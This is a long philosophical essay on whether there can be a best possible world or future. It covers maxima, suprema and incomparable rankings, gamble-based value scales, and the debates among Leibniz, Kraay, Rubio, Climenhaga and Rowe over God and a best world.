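# The no-best-world problem and futures with no maximum value

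## What it means for there to be no best future

The no-best-world problem arises if, for every way the world could go, there is a better way. Suppose ten billion people will live long and happy lives, and we add one more happy life without affecting anyone else. If the extra life makes the future better, adding another will make it better again, and so on without end. "The best possible future" would then refer to nothing, just as "the largest whole number" does.

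The example rests on an assumption that can be disputed. Leibniz held that exactly one world is best, and many people doubt that a future gets better merely by getting fuller. But we can ask what it would mean for there to be no best future without first settling whether there is one. The comparison with whole numbers oversimplifies the answer, because a set of futures can lack a best one for quite different reasons.

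### Worlds, rankings and the top of a ranking

A possible world is a complete way things could be, including the past, present and future. Calling one world better than another places them in a betterness ordering, a ranking of worlds or futures by how good they are. According to Kraay (2008), in *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds*, a world's place in this ordering depends on which good-making and bad-making properties it has, and to what degree. Kraay (2010), in *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, lists the variety of phenomena and the balance of moral over immoral actions among the traditional candidates for good-making properties. He adds that a good-making property may stop improving a world past a certain point, which is one way to resist the claim that a world with ten billion and one happy lives is better than a world with ten billion.

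A maximum, or best, member of a set is one that is at least as good as every other member. If three futures have values of 3, 5 and 9, the best is the one with a value of 9. If two futures tie at 9, each is a best future, though neither can be called "the best future". Such ties may be common. Kraay gives the example of two worlds that differ by one grain of sand on one beach and seem equally good.

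A maximal option is one that no other option beats, while a maximum is at least as good as every other option. Bueno, Cotrina and García (2023) observe in *Existence and uniqueness of maximal elements for preference relations* that every maximum is maximal, and that the two coincide if the ranking is complete, meaning that of any two options at least one is at least as good as the other. Without completeness, an option can be maximal without being a maximum. Suppose three futures score (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) for happiness and knowledge, and one future is better than another if and only if it does at least as well on both counts and better on at least one. Then (3, 1) and (1, 3) both beat (1, 1), but neither is at least as good as the other, so both are maximal and there is no maximum.

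An upper bound of a set of values is a number that no value in the set exceeds, and the supremum is the least upper bound. If the possible futures have the values 3, 5 and 9, then 9, 10 and 1,000 are all upper bounds, and 9 is the supremum. One of the futures has that value, so the supremum is attained. If the values are instead 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on without end, the supremum is 1, because the values get as close to 1 as one likes without reaching it. This supremum is unattained, and the set has no largest member.

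### Four ways a best can be missing

In the simplest case, the values of the possible futures increase without limit, as in 1, 2, 3 and so on. These values have no upper bound, so they have no supremum among the real numbers and no maximum. There is no maximal option either, because each future is followed by a better one. The extra-life example is a case of this kind if every life adds the same amount of value.

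In the series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., the future at place *n* has the value *n*/(*n* + 1), so the values approach 1 without reaching it. Here too every future is worse than the next, so there is neither a maximum nor a maximal option. But the possible further gain shrinks along the series. Someone who has reached the 99th future, with a value of 0.99, can keep moving to better ones forever and still gain less than 0.01 in total.

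The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued most forcefully that some options cannot be ranked against each other. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks: the total destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people somewhere else. Even after reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may find neither rescue at least as good as the other, so he has no best option. But if both rescues are better than anything else he could do, both are maximal, meaning that no available option is better, and he can sensibly choose either. Incomparability can therefore rule out a best option and still leave maximal ones, unlike an endless series of better and better options, which has no maximal option.

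Options that cannot be ranked against each other cannot simply be treated as equally good. Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, show why with three options: saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a slightly larger sum. Suppose someone cannot rank saving the life against either sum. If saving the life and winning the smaller sum were equally good, winning the larger sum would have to be better than saving the life, but the person cannot rank those two either. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are therefore both maximal, and there is no best option.

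Sen also distinguishes incompleteness that no amount of reasoning could remove from provisional incompleteness, which more information or thought would resolve. If the gaps in a ranking of futures are provisional, a best future may exist even though no one can yet identify it, and people may have to act before anyone can. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this need to act the "decisional inescapability" of choice.

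Even a finite set of worlds can have no best member, because rankings can be circular. Suppose we score three worlds on three counts, giving A (1, 2, 3), B (2, 3, 1) and C (3, 1, 2), and one world is better than another if it wins on at least two of the three counts. B beats A on the first two counts, C beats B on the first and last, and A beats C on the last two. Every world loses to another, so none is maximal. A ranking that contains a circle can still have a best world, however. If we add a fourth world with the scores (4, 4, 4), it beats the other three.

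When options beat one another in a circle, economists can fall back on the Schwartz set. *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (Andrikopoulos and Sampanis, 2026) describes this set, which combines the smallest groups of options that nothing outside the group beats. Among finitely many options there is always at least one such group, though it can be too large to be useful. In the circle of A, B and C, it contains all three. For the endless series 1, 2, 3 and so on, the Schwartz set is empty, because any group that nothing outside it beats must contain every number from some point upwards, and removing its lowest number leaves a smaller group that also qualifies.

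In his 2008 survey, Kraay states the no-best-world thesis, which is central to the philosophical debate, as the claim that for every world God has the power to actualize (make actual), there is a better one God could actualize instead. This is stronger than the claim that there is no best world. It holds when values rise without limit or towards an unattained limit and, taken literally, it also holds of the circle. But it fails when two worlds are each better than all the rest but unranked against each other, because God could not actualize a better world than either. Kraay avoids this complication by assuming, for simplicity, that all worlds are comparable. That is a large assumption, and someone who rejects it can deny that there is a best world without accepting the thesis.

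### When a best must exist

A finite set of options has a best member if the ranking is complete and transitive, where transitive means that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. To find a best option, we can compare two options, keep one that is at least as good as the other, compare it with a third, and continue until the list runs out. Completeness ensures that each comparison has a result, and transitivity ensures that the option we keep is at least as good as everything eliminated earlier. In the circle, where transitivity fails, B replaces A and C replaces B, so the process ends with C even though A is better than C.

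It is a strong assumption that there are only finitely many possible worlds. The other standard guarantee of a best option allows infinitely many options, but requires compactness and upper semicontinuity. A range of numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, meaning that it has finite end points and includes them. Upper semicontinuity means that value never drops suddenly in the limit. If a series of options approaches some final option, that option is at least as valuable as the level their values were approaching.

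Suppose a civilisation can put any fraction of a star's energy to good use, from 0 to 1 inclusive, and the value of the result equals the fraction. The best choice is 1. Now suppose some heat always escapes, so that every fraction below 1 is possible but 1 itself is not. The range no longer includes its upper end point, so there is no best choice. The civilisation can always improve on 0.9 with 0.99, on 0.99 with 0.999, and so on. Or suppose the civilisation can use all the energy, but doing so wrecks the machinery and yields a value of 0. The range is closed and bounded again, but there is still no best choice because the value drops suddenly at 1. If the value jumped upwards at 1 instead, 1 would still be the best choice.

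The two conditions are enough to guarantee a best option. Some sequence of options has values that approach the supremum. Because the range is compact, some of these options converge to an option in the range. Value does not drop in the limit, so that option's value is at least the supremum. No option can have a higher value, so it is a best option.

A version of the result does not require assigning numerical values to the options. Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, proved that a continuous ranking without cycles has a maximal option on any compact set. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis point out that in infinite sets the absence of cycles is not enough by itself. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, and so on has no largest number. Compactness is not enough by itself either. Bueno and colleagues construct a complete ranking of the numbers from 0 to 1 in which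 no number is at least as good as all the others. In their ranking, 0 is at least as good as 1, and 1 is at least as good as 1/2, but 0 is not at least as good as 1/2.

These conditions guarantee a best option, but one can exist without them. Suppose the options are all fractions strictly between 0 and 1, and the value of *s* is *s*(1 − *s*). The best choice is 1/2, even though the range excludes both end points. So even if there are infinitely many possible worlds, that alone does not settle whether one of them is best. Compactness is also harder to apply to worlds than to fractions, because it depends on which options count as close to each other. Closeness between fractions has a familiar meaning, but we would have to define closeness between complete histories of the universe before we could say whether the set of them is compact.

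### Value measured by gambles

The values 1, 2, 3, … and 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … rank a sequence of futures identically, because replacing each *n* with *n*/(*n* + 1) doesn't change which futures are better than which. Distinguishing futures whose values approach a ceiling from futures whose values rise without limit therefore requires a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful.

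The usual scale comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it from comparisons between gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use it to define the value of futures in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-best future would be to reach. They start with a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also be continuous, meaning that, given a better, a middling and a worse outcome, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middling one. Finally, it must satisfy independence, meaning that mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, never changes which of the two is better. If the ranking meets these conditions, we can give each outcome a number so that one prospect is better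 than another exactly when the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers is higher.

Suppose extinction has the value 0 and some excellent future, E, has the value 1. We can then find the value of a middling future, M, by comparing M for certain with a gamble that yields E with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 the gamble is better, when *p* is close to 0 M is better, and at exactly one probability in between they are equally good. If that probability is 0.6, the value of M is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* has a medical case with the same structure, in which a patient will die within weeks unless she has an operation that will either give her a long and happy life or kill her on the table. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions imply that having the operation and declining it are equally good at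 exactly one chance of success.

The method also reaches outcomes that lie outside the two fixed points:

- If E for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of G or extinction, then G has the value 2, since half of 2 is 1.
- If extinction is exactly as good as a 90% chance of E and a 10% chance of some dreadful future D, then 0 = 0.9 + 0.1*d*, and D has the value −9.

Two fixed points determine the whole scale because only its zero and unit are free to choose, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other numbering that fits the same ranking of prospects has the form *av* + *b*, with *a* positive, and two known values determine *a* and *b*. Someone who sets extinction at 20 and E at 70 will find M at 50, and (50 − 20)/(70 − 20) is again 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1, defining the latter by a percentile of how well things could go.

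On such a scale, whether value has an upper bound affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose that the supremum is 1 and that a civilisation has reached 0.99. No further improvement is worth a 1% risk of extinction, because a 99% chance of a value below 1 has an expected value below 0.99. Suppose instead that value is unbounded and that the civilisation has reached 1. Then some future is worth more than 1,000, and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it, and extinction otherwise, is better than staying put.

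A count of happy lives is not a value in this sense, because each additional life could make the future better while the gains shrink so fast that value never passes some ceiling. The opening example leaves open whether value has such a ceiling, and the answer matters a good deal. The scale also requires a complete and transitive ranking of prospects, which rules out unranked pairs and circular rankings. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views do not fit these requirements. Continuity can also be disputed. A patient who would choose the operation at any chance of success, however small, has no point of indifference, so her long and happy life would need an infinite value.

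### Best possible and best achievable

Most people who talk about the best future mean the best that somebody could bring about. Achievable worlds are only some of the possible ones, and there may be a best achievable world even if there is no best possible world. Bueno and colleagues use a simple ranking that shows how this can happen. On an endless line where points further right are always better, no point is maximal. Under the same ranking, if the options are limited to the stretch from 0 to 1, the point at 1 is the unique maximal option. Limits on the matter and energy within reach might restrict a civilisation's options in the same way.

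Limiting the possible worlds to those an agent can achieve might not leave a best one. The even numbers are only some of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, but they still have no largest member. There can also be a best possible world but no best achievable one. This happens if the possible values run from 0 to 1 inclusive and an agent can achieve every value except 1.

Even the theological debate is about achievable worlds in this sense. Kraay discusses only worlds that God could actualize, and he finds persuasive the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that some possible worlds are not among them. God might be unable to actualize some worlds because, on many theists' view, free creatures help determine which world becomes actual. Whether the no-best-world thesis is true therefore always depends on what the agent in question can do. It could be true for a being that can add happy lives forever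 even if it is false for a civilisation that will eventually run out of stars.

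## Whether there is a best possible world

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) rejected the no-best-world thesis, even for a being that can add happy lives forever. He held that God had created the best of all possible worlds and that any other would have been worse overall, even if the evils in this one make it seem otherwise to us. His view requires that there be a best possible world, and he argued that there is one.

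### Leibniz's argument from God's reasons

Leibniz, in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, an extract from his *Theodicy* of 1710, uses "world" for the whole succession and collection of existing things. Everything that ever exists therefore belongs to one world, and God can create only one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God never acts without a sufficient reason.
2. If no possible world were best, God would have had no sufficient reason to create any of them.
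3. God has created a world.
4. So one possible world is best.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose the possible worlds have the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and God creates the one worth 50. The world worth 51 is better, so the goodness of the world he chose can't explain why he chose it. Leibniz goes further and holds that a smaller good that blocks a bigger one is a sort of evil, and that a God who could have done better would have something to correct.

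A tie for best world is as much of a problem as an endless series of better worlds. In an early piece translated in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, Leibniz says that one series of things must stand out from all the others, because otherwise nothing would explain why it exists and they don't. Kraay mentions a modern version of this worry, that infinitely many equally good worlds would paralyse God's will. So the argument, if it works, shows that there is exactly one best world.

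One can agree that God needs reasons and still reject the second premise. The goodness of a world worth 50 is a reason to create it rather than nothing, but not a reason to create it rather than the world worth 51. Leibniz wanted a reason to choose one world over every other, and it is unclear why a perfectly rational agent must always have one. The argument also won't persuade anyone who doesn't already believe in a creator. Someone convinced that there is no best world can even reverse it and conclude that no perfect being has created anything, which is close to what the philosopher William Rowe argues.

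Leibniz also considered the objection that God could not produce the best, because he could always have made a more perfect creature than any he did make. In his reply, quoted in *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds* (Climenhaga 2018), Leibniz grants that another creature can always surpass a given one. But he argues that the same need not be true of the universe, which is infinite because it extends through all future eternity. An opponent will have to maintain that universes get better and better without end, and Leibniz thinks that nobody can prove this.

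The reply is fair as a point about parts and wholes. Every whole number is smaller than some other whole number, yet no collection of whole numbers contains anything that the collection of all of them lacks. The appeal to infinity is weaker, for a reason Leibniz himself gave. In a letter of April 1716 to his correspondent Louis Bourguet, which also appears in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, he compares the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Both exceed every finite number, but he calls the second infinitely greater. (After a thousand terms, the first is about 7.5 and the second is 1,000.) He infers that the perfection of a system can be infinite without being the greatest possible. The reply therefore doesn't rule out that one infinite universe might surpass another.

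### A history with no best moment

Leibniz had already written to Bourguet about the world's perfection in August 1715. He drew three shapes, in which width stands for time and height for how perfect the world is at each moment. The rectangle represents a world that is always equally perfect, which Leibniz thought more likely had no beginning. The triangle represents a world that had a beginning and has improved ever since. The hyperbola represents a world that has been improving from all eternity. He could not see how reason alone would decide between them, but he wrote that even if the world keeps improving and no moment is ever absolutely perfect, the whole sequence can still be the most perfect of all possible sequences.

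It is coherent for the best possible history to get better every day. Suppose that a world can have a perfection of at most *n* on day *n*. The history that runs 1, 2, 3 and so on is then at least as good on every day as any other possible history, so it is the best.

Whether there is a best history depends on the limit, however. If perfection could reach 2*n* on day *n*, the history 2, 4, 6 and so on would be better every day. There would be no best triangle without a limit on its slope, and no best rectangle without a limit on its height. Leibniz mentions such a limit when he supposes that nature could not receive all its perfection at once, but he doesn't argue for it. He calls the whole sequence the best on the ground that God always chooses the best possible, so the diagrams don't independently support the argument from God's reasons.

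Scholars disagree about which shape he favoured. Strickland, in *Leibniz on Whether the World Increases in Perfection*, argues against the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy, who had claimed that Leibniz believed in a universe that progresses endlessly. On Strickland's reading, the world's perfection at a moment is the sum of its creatures' power, knowledge and goodness. Leibniz thought the number of creatures fixed, so the sum can rise only if the creatures improve, and they lose at death much of what they gain in this life. Strickland concludes that Leibniz leaned towards the rectangle in the mid-1690s but was undecided by 1710. He attributes the doubt to Leibniz's later view that, in the afterlife, the blessed improve without limit while the damned can sink only so far. With infinitely many creatures in both groups, Leibniz could not work out the sum.

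In a note from about 1689 or 1690, included in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, Leibniz says that the world continuously increases in perfection. He argues that happiness requires perpetual progress to new pleasures, and that remaining in the same state, however excellent, would be torpor. In a note from the mid-1690s he adds that if every degree of perfection can be increased, a universe that keeps improving is more perfect than one that doesn't. If so, the best history would have no best moment, because it would always go on to improve.

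### One more good life

Leibniz had challenged his opponents to prove that worlds get better without end. The simplest attempt adds lives one at a time:

1. For any possible world, there is another that contains everything in it and one more good life.
2. The world with the extra life is better.
3. So for any possible world, there is a better one.

Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, in *God and Possible Worlds*, distinguish several versions of the no-best-world claim. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga suggests only that there might be no best world, because for any world of happy people there could be another with more very happy people. Richard Swinburne makes the stronger claim that adding conscious beings who enjoy their world always makes it better. George Schlesinger argues that there is no logical limit to how desirable a creature's condition can be, so a world could keep improving even if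 its population never grew. He concedes that a world might still be best in other respects, and his critics reply that welfare may well have an upper limit.

Philosophers who hold that for every possible world there is a better one often draw on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Climenhaga quotes a passage from Aquinas that supports a version of this view based on adding kinds of creatures rather than lives. Aquinas writes that no single creature could adequately represent God's goodness, so God made many different ones, each supplying what the others lack. If variety makes a world better in this way, adding one more species should improve any world.

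An argument that our world could be better may be far from showing that every world could be. Climenhaga reports that the philosopher R. K. Perkins imagines a world just like ours except that a neighbour's Irish terrier has a slightly milder toothache. If that world is better, ours is not the best. But such improvements end once there is no pain left to relieve, whereas lives can be added without limit.

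The second premise fails if a world is as good as the average life in it. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 90 each. Adding an eleventh person with a welfare of 79, which is still a good life, lowers the average to 89. A defender of the addition argument can instead add a life that is better than average, but only if such a life is possible. If no life can be better than 100, a world in which everybody has 100 has the highest possible average. On the average view, the argument therefore works only if welfare has no limit, as Schlesinger claims. If a world is only as good as its worst life, the argument fails even if welfare has no limit, because adding a life can never raise the minimum.

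Harmony is another reason to doubt that adding a good life always improves a world. Climenhaga suspects that the value of a world can't be divided among its parts, and compares it to a symphony, in which the contribution of each passage depends on the rest. Leibniz similarly thought that the shadows in a painting are good because they bring out the light. If worlds are like this, another good life could spoil one, just as another bar could spoil a finished piece of music. But harmony would give us a best world only if there were a world that no possible addition would improve. A defender of the addition argument can place the new life in a region causally isolated from the rest, where it is hard to see what it could spoil. Kraay makes a similar point in reply to the suggestion that a bad isolated universe might improve the whole, as dissonance can improve music.

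If variety is what counts, another life much like the existing ones may add nothing. The argument then works only if there is always a new kind of life to add, which may not be true. Climenhaga points out that if something like a genetic code distinguishes one species from another, we could in principle list all the possible species, since each code is finite. An infinite world could then contain every species on the list.

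Leibniz had his own reason to discount numbers. In a passage that Strickland quotes, he tests whether something is a perfection by asking whether it can have a highest degree. Knowledge and power pass, but number fails because the idea of a greatest number is contradictory. A count of good lives would fail too. But a critic can fairly object that this test builds a maximum into the definition of perfection, when the dispute was over whether goodness has one.

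The first premise is hard to deny for finite worlds, but it is less clear for a world that already contains infinitely many lives. We can pair the numbers 2, 4, 6, … with the numbers 0, 2, 4, …, matching 2 with 0, 4 with 2 and so on, and none are left over. In one sense, then, the two lists are the same size, but in another the second is larger, since it contains everything in the first and 0 as well. Likewise, adding one life to an infinite population would leave it the same size in the first sense, even though it now included somebody new. The two leading modern defences of an unbeatable world both develop another possibility, that a world might contain so much that there was nothing left to add.

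### A multiverse with nothing left to add

Kraay accepts that good things are worth adding but argues that the additions come to an end. He defines a universe as a causally closed whole whose parts are connected in space and time, and he allows that one possible world may contain many universes. Some universes are worth creating because their value exceeds some objective threshold, and others are not. He proposes that an unsurpassable being would create and sustain every universe that was worth it and no others, since a being that failed on either count could have done better. The "theistic multiverse" is the possible world that contains all and only these worthwhile universes.

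Kraay argues that no world is better than the theistic multiverse. Any other world must contain different universes, so it either leaves out a worthy universe, and lacks something good, or includes an unworthy one, and has a defect that the multiverse avoids. He thinks the same considerations show that no other world is equally good, and concludes that theists should regard the multiverse as the unique best of all the worlds God could make actual.

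Our universe need not be especially good for this to be true, since it only has to clear the threshold. Kraay allows that an atheist could argue that it falls below the threshold, for instance because no universe with pointless animal suffering is worth creating. He leaves open whether his conclusion counts for or against the existence of God.

Someone who judges a world by the average value of its universes will object to the elimination argument. Kraay imagines, for simplicity, that exactly 1,000 universes of different values are worth creating. Leaving out the worst 100 would raise the average, so the remaining 900 might seem to make a better world. He replies that it is natural to think we could improve that world by putting the other 100 back. A committed averager will not find this natural, but by the same reasoning must also accept that God should create only the best universe, which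 is an uncomfortable position to defend.

A harder problem for Kraay is that some worthy universes seem to exclude each other. In Climenhaga's example, he had toast for breakfast one morning but could have had oatmeal. The universe where he had oatmeal is presumably worth creating if ours is, but he can't exist in both. Kraay responds that, if God exists, the theistic multiverse is the only possible world. Nobody could then have existed in a universe other than their own, so the conflict disappears. This solution is drastic, because it implies that nothing could have gone differently and that the best possible world is best only because it is the only one.

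*In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) offers a less demanding repair, then uses it to argue against Kraay's whole construction. The repair is for the multiverse to contain a duplicate of each worthy universe in place of the original. But if it can contain one duplicate, it can presumably contain two, or infinitely many. Cardinal numbers measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones, and there is no largest cardinal, because a set always has more subsets than members. (A set of three things has eight subsets.) So however many copies of each universe the multiverse has, there is a larger cardinal, and a multiverse with that many copies would be better. To stop the series, Kraay would need at least one copy of each universe for every cardinal number.

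Rubio argues that no world could contain as many non-sets, such as tables and people, as there are cardinal numbers. On a common picture of sets, we build them up in stages, starting from things that are not sets. At the first stage there is a set of all these things. If we could pair some of them off with the cardinals, set theory's axiom of replacement would imply that the cardinals form a set too. There would then be a largest cardinal, which is impossible.

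Kraay denies that a world can contain exact copies of a universe, because he holds that things alike in every respect are the same thing. Rubio disagrees, but his argument also works with near copies. Bosons, a class of particles, can share a location, so a stack of them could be added to a worthy universe at a spot where they make no difference to anyone. For each cardinal number, there is a variant of that universe with that many bosons in the stack, and all the variants are equally worthy. There are then too many worthy universes for any world to contain, so the phrase "the world with every worthy universe" doesn't refer to any world.

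The objection is strong, and the ways to avoid it have serious drawbacks. Kraay could reject the claim that there is a set of all the things that are not sets. He could also deny that boson stacks of every size are possible, and his view that there is only one possible world may force him to deny this anyway. But he would then have to explain why the limit on their size falls where it does.

A third response relies on a weaker principle, which Kraay attributes to the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, that God must create at least one universe of every significant kind. Universes that differ only by some idle bosons are presumably of the same kind, so God need not create all of them. Kraay complains that O'Connor never explains what a kind is. The larger difficulty is that a second universe of each kind would make the world better still, unless repetition adds no value. There can therefore be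 a best multiverse under this principle only if some additional good universes are not improvements.

### Infinitely many lives of infinite value

Climenhaga defends a weaker claim than either Leibniz or Kraay. He argues that no world is better than ours, but allows that other worlds may be equally good or impossible to rank against it. Our world would then be maximal, though perhaps not a maximum.

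Climenhaga is replying to an argument for atheism. The first step is that God, if he existed, would create a world only if he could not have created a better one. The second is that he could have created a better world than this. People who defend the second step usually say that the world would be better with more people or less pain. Climenhaga answers that a God who cared about such things would always care about them. Any reason God has to create ten billion people is also a reason to create more, so God will go on creating them forever. Climenhaga also assumes that people live eternally in an afterlife, and that each of them at some point becomes morally perfect and enjoys full communion with God. Every life is then infinitely good, and there are infinitely many of them. Listed person by person, the value of the world is ∞, ∞, ∞ and so on, so the total, average and minimum are all infinite.

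Climenhaga grants for the sake of argument that a world gets better if it keeps everyone it has and gains another person with a good life. But if God is free in what he goes on to create, there may be no fact yet about who will exist, and so no definite population that God could have added someone to.

Even with a definite population, the addition argument faces a dilemma about what makes people who they are. If nearly everything about a person is essential to being that person, as Leibniz thought, two different worlds can't contain the same people, so no other world contains all of ours and more. If very little is essential, say only a genetic code, we could list the possible people as we list the whole numbers, and God might create all of them, leaving nobody to add. The argument therefore needs more possible people than such a list could hold. If they still form a set, God could presumably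 create them all, however large the set is. If they are too many to form a set, Climenhaga thinks God might create too many for any cardinal number to measure, and it is unclear what it would mean for God to create more.

The other way to improve the world would be to make existing things better. According to Climenhaga, an infinitely good life cannot be improved, so an objector has to find smaller bearers of value. Moments of time are the obvious candidates, but Climenhaga has a good case against them. Suppose God creates one person a day forever, and each lives for that day only and enjoys one unit of happiness. Now suppose God creates exactly the same people at a rate of two a day. The second world has two units of happiness each day instead of one, yet nobody is better off.

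A toothache could always have been milder, but Climenhaga doubts that the milder toothache would be the same experience. If it wouldn't be, we can't say that God has improved the experience. He adds that a small change in an infinite world can have endless effects. If God had prevented some injury, the victim's character, friendships and eventual reconciliation with God might all have been different. The two worlds could then differ in infinitely many places, which would probably make them impossible to rank.

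By this standard, a world can rather easily be unsurpassable. The argument doesn't depend on how much people suffer before they reach communion with God, so it would apply equally to a world with a far worse history than ours, as long as everyone eventually reached that communion. Climenhaga claims only that the evils we see don't show that the world as a whole could have been better, and doesn't claim to have explained why God permits them.

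Rubio grants the theological assumptions but disputes the way of comparing worlds. He argues that we can compare two worlds without giving each a total, by subtracting each item's value in one world from its value in the other and adding up the differences. If four things have the values 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one world and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in another, the differences add up to 4 and the first world is better. A thing that exists in only one of the worlds counts as 0 in the other. For infinite values, Rubio uses the surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is such a number, ω − ω is 0 and ω + 1 is greater than ω.

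With this method, a world can improve even if it already contains infinitely many good lives. If infinitely many people each have a life worth 10, adding a man called Raul whose life is also worth 10 makes the world better by 10. Replacing Raul with two other people, Lora and Terrence, whose lives are worth 10 each, improves the world by another 10, since it loses 10 and gains 20. All three worlds have the same infinite number of people by the pairing test. Replacing Raul differs from both kinds of change that Climenhaga considers, because it removes somebody and improves nobody's life.

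Rubio argues that there are people left to add by pointing to sperm and egg pairs that could have met but never did. On one common view of identity, each pair would have produced a particular person who now will never exist. It is hard to believe that every such person would have prevented someone else from existing, especially one who would have died in infancy. God also couldn't create too many people for any cardinal number to measure, for the same reason that a multiverse couldn't contain that many universes. Rubio thinks an open future makes no difference to this. Even if nobody can yet say who will exist, history will turn out in one of the complete ways it could, and there could have been more people than in any of them.

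His last case concerns a boy, Clarence, who eats a middling strawberry on his first birthday. In another world, God makes the same strawberry taste as good as the best ones. Clarence forgets it, it doesn't affect anything he later does, and both worlds lead to the same infinite goods. The only difference is that one moment of his life is worth 2 in the second world and 1 in the first. So the second world is better, though both satisfy all the theological assumptions.

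This is hard for Climenhaga to answer. He may be right that most changes would spread through an infinite future, but he needs there to be no better world at all, and adding one harmless strawberry is enough to make a world better. The case does depend on the rest of Clarence's life being the same in both worlds. Rubio goes too far in thinking that his method would work even if no experience could occur in more than one world. Each of Clarence's experiences would then count as 0 in the other world, and the comparison would include infinitely many terms of +ω and infinitely many of −ω, which have no definite sum. Climenhaga could therefore defend his view by insisting that experiences never recur from one world to another. But it would be strange if that made the worlds impossible to rank, since everything after the strawberry goes exactly the same way in both.

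Rubio concedes that he has offered no positive argument that there is no best world. But if he is right that a world could always contain a larger number of people, whatever number we start from, then the first premise of the addition argument holds for infinite worlds as well as finite ones. Anyone who believes in a best world then has to deny the second premise and hold that adding one more good life would not improve some worlds.

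## Whether a perfect being could create a world that could be better

If one more good life always improves a world, every creator, however powerful, makes a world that could have been better. Leibniz thought that a perfect being in that position would create nothing. William Rowe concluded instead that there would be no perfect being. He assumes the no-best-world thesis and asks whether a creator whose world is surpassable must be surpassable too.

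### Rowe's argument

The argument rests on what Rowe calls Principle B, which Kierland and Swenson (2012), in *Ability-based objections to no-best-world arguments*, quote from his book *Can God Be Free?* (2004). It concerns what follows "if an omniscient being creates a world when there is a better world" and the better world is one "that it could have created". What follows, according to Rowe, is that "it is possible that there exists a being morally better than it". Traditional theists hold that God is unsurpassable, meaning that no better being is even possible. The argument then runs as follows:

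1. If a being is perfect, no morally better being is possible.
2. For every world that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could create, there is a better one it could create instead.
3. If an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible (Principle B).
4. So whichever world an all-powerful, all-knowing being creates, a morally better being is possible.
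5. So no all-powerful, all-knowing being that creates a world is perfect.

In the endless series of worlds worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, a creator who makes the one worth 50 could have made the one worth 51, so a morally better being is possible. The same would be true of a creator who chose the world worth a billion. Kraay (2010) points out in *The Problem of No Best World* that this argument would work even if evil were impossible, and that it is meant to show that a perfect creator is impossible, not merely unlikely.

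The conclusion allows for a perfect being that creates nothing. To rule this out, Almeida (2008), in *The Metaphysics of Perfect Beings*, uses a premise that Rowe takes from the philosopher Norman Kretzmann, which is that a perfectly good and all-powerful being would have to create something. With that premise, the argument shows that no perfect being exists.

Principle B links the value of a world directly to the goodness of its creator. Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, divides this link into two steps. If the world could have been better, then, other things being equal, the act of creating it could have been better. If the act could have been better, then, other things being equal, so could the being who performed it. In everyday life, the first step often fails because of ignorance. A doctor who prescribes the right drug to a patient with an undetectable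 allergy gets a bad result, but given what she knew, she could not have acted better. The first step cannot fail for this reason when the creator is all-knowing.

The philosopher Brian Leftow has proposed a different excuse. If creatures have free will, how good the world is depends partly on choices that God doesn't control, so the world could have been better even though God's act could not. Kraay first thought this promising, but by 2010 he had rejected it because those choices are part of what creatures produce rather than what God produces. A simpler objection is that even if God can't make people choose well, he can presumably still add things whose value doesn't depend on their choices, so the excuse works only if those other improvements run out.

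Rowe says little in favour of Principle B itself. He finds it plausible, if not self-evident, that a being who knowingly does less good than it could is not the best possible being. Kraay replies that this nearly restates the principle. Rowe's better argument is a challenge to theists who believe that God would have to create the best world if there were one. Since they seem to accept Principle B in that case, he asks why they should give it up when there is no best world. Kraay answers that much of what seems obvious about finite sets is false of infinite ones. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why this principle in particular should fail. One possible explanation is that a creator who passes over the best world could have met Principle B's standard by creating it, whereas no choice meets that standard when there is no best world.

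### Rival creators

Immanuel Kant argued from the possibility of a being better than God before Rowe did. Grover (2004), in *Rival creator arguments and the best of all possible worlds*, finds the argument in Kant's lectures on philosophical theology. Kant argued that if a better world than the one God willed were possible, a better will would be possible too, because the better will is the one that chooses what is better. A being with that will would then be possible and would be better than God, which is a contradiction. Kant concluded that God's world is the best possible. The philosopher Philip Quinn gave a similar argument in 1982 and specified that the better being would be all-powerful.

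Leibniz did not use a rival creator in his argument, because he thought it absurd enough that God could have done better. But a theist can deny that this is absurd and say that God is perfect as long as nobody else could have done better. Grover introduced rival creators to block this reply.

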